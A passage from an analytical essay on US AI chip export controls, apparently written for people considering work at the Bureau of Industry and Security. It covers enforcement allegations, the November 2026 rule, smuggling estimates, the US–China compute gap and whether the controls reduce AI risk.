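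Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). In their November statement, Commerce and the Department of Justice said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. Those results show that enforcement continued, but they don't rule out interference, because a count of successful cases leaves out any that were dropped early.

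The newest testimony doesn't settle the matter, because it came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is in no position to say what Lutnick told investigators inside Commerce. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December, then withdrew. After Republican criticism, a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, according to a Politico report relayed in *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.

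### The rule of 16 November 2026

People who favour BIS jobs can reply that political priorities change quickly, and that a government ready to act needs people who know how. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported growing pressure in Congress for tighter limits four days before the date on the new chip rule. The administration had spent much of the year opening up sales to China, but the rule was one of the broadest chip controls so far.

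The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, and the public has 60 days from then to comment. It restricts overseas data centres that rent compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS will review licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

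The rule lets the Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, add to the five countries where the risk of diversion now triggers a licence requirement. It also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to get advanced chips made abroad.

Finally, the rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, in its last week. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the requirement and never enforced it, but took another 18 months to repeal it formally. The work that went into drafting it had very little direct effect, and anyone who drafts regulations near the end of a presidency runs the same risk.

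The November rule is weak evidence that career staff at BIS shape major rules. It amends ten parts of the export regulations, which seems too much to write in the four days after Mollenkamp's article, so some preparation probably came first. But BIS attributed the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council, as the previous section noted, and the rule lists two BIS division directors as contacts for questions. Career staff at BIS may have contributed a lot or very little.

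The rule does make the staff who apply it more important. Data centres that already provide significant compute to the affected companies must get a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. If applications still take 62 days on average, a data centre has about four weeks to apply if it wants an answer in time. Officers also have to trace ownership through layers of companies and work out whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a large model. A shortage of people who can do this would mean long delays or poor checks.

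### Whether vacancies help a newcomer

Vacancies raise d, because there may be no next candidate, but tight political control lowers p. In the invented example from the previous section, p was 10% and d was 0.3, so the hire was worth 3% of V. If the post would otherwise stay mostly empty, d might rise to 0.9, but if appointees now make most decisions, p might fall to 2%. The hire would then be worth 1.8% of V. When d triples, the hire is worth more than before only if p falls by less than two-thirds.

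The reason for the vacancy also matters. If the previous employee left for a better salary, a successor may inherit a useful role, but if they left because superiors ignored their advice, the successor will probably have the same problem, with fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. However, the bureau has been giving some senior people two jobs at once, so a capable newcomer might get serious responsibility early.

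Licensing looks like the work most exposed to political control. If applications are waiting for Kessler, another officer can't shorten the queue much, and the largest AI chip deals are the ones that he, Lutnick or Trump are most likely to decide personally. If the administration is right that closer control hasn't caused a backlog, staff shortages probably explain more of the delay and an extra officer would help more. Officers can still write the conditions on a sale and spot a suspicious buyer, and an appointee who can veto a licence still needs someone to notice its problems.

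Influence in rule-writing is less steady. A specialist might spend a year on proposals that appointees ignore, then, within a few days, get a technical point into a rule covering half the world's data centres. The work suits someone who can tolerate long periods without results and who plans to stay past January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, though recent departures make it less certain that they could stay that long.

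Enforcement has the best hiring prospects because the new money is going there. Agents have also stopped shipments and built cases under the current leadership. But the most serious allegations of interference concern enforcement too. If the CBS account is right, investigators kept some cases going by taking them to the FBI, so appointees at Commerce didn't fully control the outcome. The same account gives someone who mainly wants to investigate chip smuggling a reason to apply to the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations as well, since both worked with BIS on the Hsu case and neither answers to the Commerce Secretary.

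## Whether chip export controls make AI safer

Even an engineer who wins every argument inside BIS can do only as much good as the policy does. The policy's value is V in the formula for marginal impact, and it can be negative. If chip controls make AI more dangerous, an employee who makes them work better does harm, and a more talented employee does more harm.

V is positive only if the controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have and that shortage lowers the risks from AI. The evidence on the first condition is fairly good, but the case for the second rests mostly on argument.

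### How much compute China has

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI based these shares on customs records. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are less powerful on average.

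Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia is projected to make 5.9 million in 2026, and its chips are much faster. Huawei's 2026 output has the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's has that of 23 million. Huawei will therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and expects that share to fall to 2% in 2027.

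Huawei's main constraint is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is probably the best evidence that export controls constrain their targets, but it concerns the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. It doesn't show whether the ban on finished chips works, which depends a lot on smuggling.

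### Smuggled and rented chips

The 2025 CNAS study modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large batches from server makers and send some on to China. Nobody knows how many of these companies exist or how much each one ships, so CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a plausible value for each unknown, works out the total, and repeats this many times. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

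Later evidence suggests that smuggling is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates, one based on the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and the other on the sellers in China's grey market. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

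Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts haven't tested most of them. Higher estimates depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Trade statistics give a rough check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap could have an innocent explanation, but it is roughly what large-scale smuggling would produce.

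None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, and reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal at the time. The November 2026 rule targets this kind of arrangement, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

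### What chip sales would do to the American lead

Small leaks add up quickly in IFP's model of the 2026 chip supply. The model, from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), counts chips in equivalents of the B300, then Nvidia's flagship. IFP assumed that American chipmakers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents, that US companies would get three-quarters of those that didn't go to China, and that Chinese chipmakers would produce 167,000.

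With no sales and no smuggling, US companies get 75% of 6.89 million, or about 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's total. If smugglers take 4% of the American chips, China gains about 276,000, more than its whole domestic industry produces, and its total rises to 443,000. The US total barely changes, but its lead falls to about 11 times because China starts from such a small base.

Legal sales would have a larger effect. Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price, and IFP modelled those sales first. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) then modelled sales of the H200, a chip from the previous Hopper generation.

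| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 times (October model) or 21–49 times (December model) |
| No sales, smugglers take 4% | 11–12 times |
| Conservative B30A sales | About 4 times or less |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 times |
| Most aggressive sales of B30As and similar chips | China 1.1 times ahead |

The December ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hoppers can't. If American labs learn to use 4-bit calculation widely, their Blackwells will provide more effective computing power. IFP also found that a Chinese lab could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50% more money, which Beijing could subsidise.

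Since then the government has moved to allow H200 sales to China. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, so three million would have more than three times the total processing performance of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered over two million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, though these may not all be delivered.

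Recent estimates of the actual lead are lower than the leads in IFP's scenarios without sales. The writer Dan Wang put it at roughly seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) put it at nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. IFP counted only chips made in 2026, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the real controls are much leakier than ideal ones.

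The controls also don't explain the whole gap. Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese labs lack compute because of both export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Beijing has also worsened the compute shortage by blocking purchases of the H20. Still, China provided about 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, according to IFP, and has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since then, even counting its own chips. The controls seem very likely to explain a substantial part of that difference.

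### Why good Chinese models don't show that the controls failed

The obvious objection is that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, a Stanford report found in April that China had "nearly erased" the American lead. Chan estimated the gap that month at several months or more, and Wang estimated it in November at six to nine months.

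Much of that closeness comes from American technology. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, attributed the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, which Chinese labs use as training data. The smuggled and rented chips reflect failures of enforcement or gaps in the rules, but training on model outputs has almost nothing to do with export controls. A lab that learns from a stronger model's answers can skip some of the expensive work of discovering how to produce them.

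A model's quality is also a poor measure of how much computing power a country has. A country can use one very large training run to produce a model that scores almost as well as the best American one, yet lack the chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of copies doing research. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips for individual frontier training runs despite its overall disadvantage. According to the paper, such runs will likely get harder for China if current trends continue, because a single one could need millions of chips by 2030.

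So the controls may have limited how much AI China can run while doing little to delay the best model it can train. If the worry is that anyone could download a model that helps build a weapon, the controls have delayed that by months at most. They look more useful against a military running AI on a huge scale, or AI systems speeding up AI research, because those dangers depend more on total compute.

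### The case that limiting China's compute lowers risk

Supporters mostly argue that a lead gives American developers time to be careful, whereas a company that is barely ahead may skip safety tests to keep its place. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US could slow frontier development without losing much strategically, because its real advantage is its compute, not a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, extra compute will mean more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel, so a country with nine times the compute could catch up quickly after a pause. Parrack lists the failure of export controls as one of the main ways the plan could go wrong.

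This is the clearest link between BIS and AI safety, but it depends on a choice that BIS doesn't make. The controls give American companies room to be cautious, but don't require them to use their lead that way. The companies could just as easily use it to go faster. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that a slowdown would also need reciprocal restraint from China.

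Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes a more political case. It fears that authoritarian governments would use the best models for automated repression and set the rules for everyone else, and it doesn't want democracies to squander their lead in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would benefit commercially from export controls, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The military argument is more concrete. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, bases it on procurement documents that show what AI the Chinese army wants to buy. But smuggling undermines this goal more than the others, because an army can do a great deal with a few thousand chips, and hundreds of thousands have probably been smuggled in. The military could still have plenty of compute even if the controls leave Chinese companies short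 of what they need for their next frontier model.

Chip controls might also help prepare for a later agreement between the US and China to limit the training of dangerous systems. Each country would want to know where the other's chips were, which is possible because chips are physical and countable. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China, and that BIS make such proof a condition of some licences. It proposed this to catch smugglers, but the same technique could help inspectors check compliance with a treaty. However, the technique works only on chips with the feature. A Chinese data centre that switches to Huawei chips is no longer covered, so controls that push China towards its own chips could leave fewer chips that an American system can monitor.

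### The case that the controls backfire

Chinese state media say the controls are speeding up self-sufficiency. Zhang (2026), in the *Global Times* article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, attributes the companies' strong results to tighter American rules and rising demand. The memory maker CXMT, which Huawei needs for its high-bandwidth memory, reported third-quarter revenue of $17.8 billion, more than seven times that of a year earlier. Huawei's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips reached 28% in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's fell to 34%, according to the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

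These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. CXMT's chief executive attributed the growth partly to high memory prices during a worldwide shortage, and Huawei can gain market share simply because Nvidia's best chips are unavailable. IFP argues that Huawei already sells everything it can make, so American sales would add to China's compute without taking customers from Huawei. Beijing also guarantees demand for domestic chips by restricting foreign ones, and has long sought self-sufficiency.

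IFP is persuasive about the next few years but less so about the long run. Huawei badly needs customer feedback to improve its software. According to IFP, DeepSeek abandoned a training run because of pressure to use Huawei's chips. Companies that can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help Huawei fix such problems. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, though Huawei's weaker chips should keep it well behind until at least 2030. What China can make in 2035 matters less if the most dangerous AI systems arrive before 2030.

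ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split among Chinese commentators between a "buy" camp, which wants the best American chips so that Chinese AI can advance faster, and others who would rather rely on domestic ones. It would be odd for so many people in China to want American chips if selling them clearly held the country back.

Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of its H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI. The industry argues more broadly that lost sales mean less money for research and less American influence over the world's AI systems. But when Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip withheld from China goes to another buyer and the company loses little. IFP adds that Chinese cloud companies could use American chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad. The industry's argument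 gets stronger if supply catches up with demand.

The objection most relevant to safety is that the controls intensify the race they are meant to help the US win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, and why anyone should assume that the US would stay in control of AI powerful enough to provide one. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has reasons to cut corners on safety, retaliate or refuse to negotiate. China's restrictions on rare-earth exports after the affiliates rule show that retaliation is a real possibility.

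Supporters can answer that China would be racing anyway and that a weaker competitor is easier to outpace safely. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls. AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which the US would peg the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, limit the quantity, and aim for a fixed American advantage instead of the largest possible one. Beijing might find this less threatening, but it would need frequent technical adjustments and would probably create more work for BIS engineers.

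### What this means for someone considering a job

For someone who thinks the controls are useful but too often evaded, the smuggling is a reason to apply. By IFP's arithmetic, halving it would raise the American lead from about 11 times to about 17 times. No single employee could do that, but a few large cases account for most of the known volume. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the alleged scheme involving Supermicro servers, compared with 1,776 chips believed to have reached China in the Texas case. Prosecutors say the company buying the Supermicro servers had far too little space to house them. An analyst who noticed that early could do more good than an agent who intercepts dozens of small shipments.

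The same person should look at engineering jobs that deal with memory and chipmaking equipment. Finished chips get more attention, but each smuggled or licensed chip is so valuable to China because its own production is limited.

Someone who thinks the controls are useless may believe that they don't limit China's compute, which the evidence mostly contradicts, or that limiting that compute doesn't make AI safer, which is easier to defend. Either belief puts V near zero. The job would still offer a clearance and useful experience, but a person with technical AI skills could get experience more relevant to their concerns by testing models at CAISI.

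The choice is less obvious for people who think the controls are harmful. They could try to narrow bad rules from inside, for example by exempting harmless products or showing that a threshold would cover chips irrelevant to frontier AI. They might even make a large difference compared with the next candidate, who would probably support the policy and might not look for those problems. But civil servants have to carry out lawful policies they oppose, and an officer can't approve a sale that the rules forbid. They would spend most of the week making the controls work. That is tolerable for someone who objects only to particular rules, but someone who wants the whole policy gone would do better to argue against it in public, from a think tank or a university.
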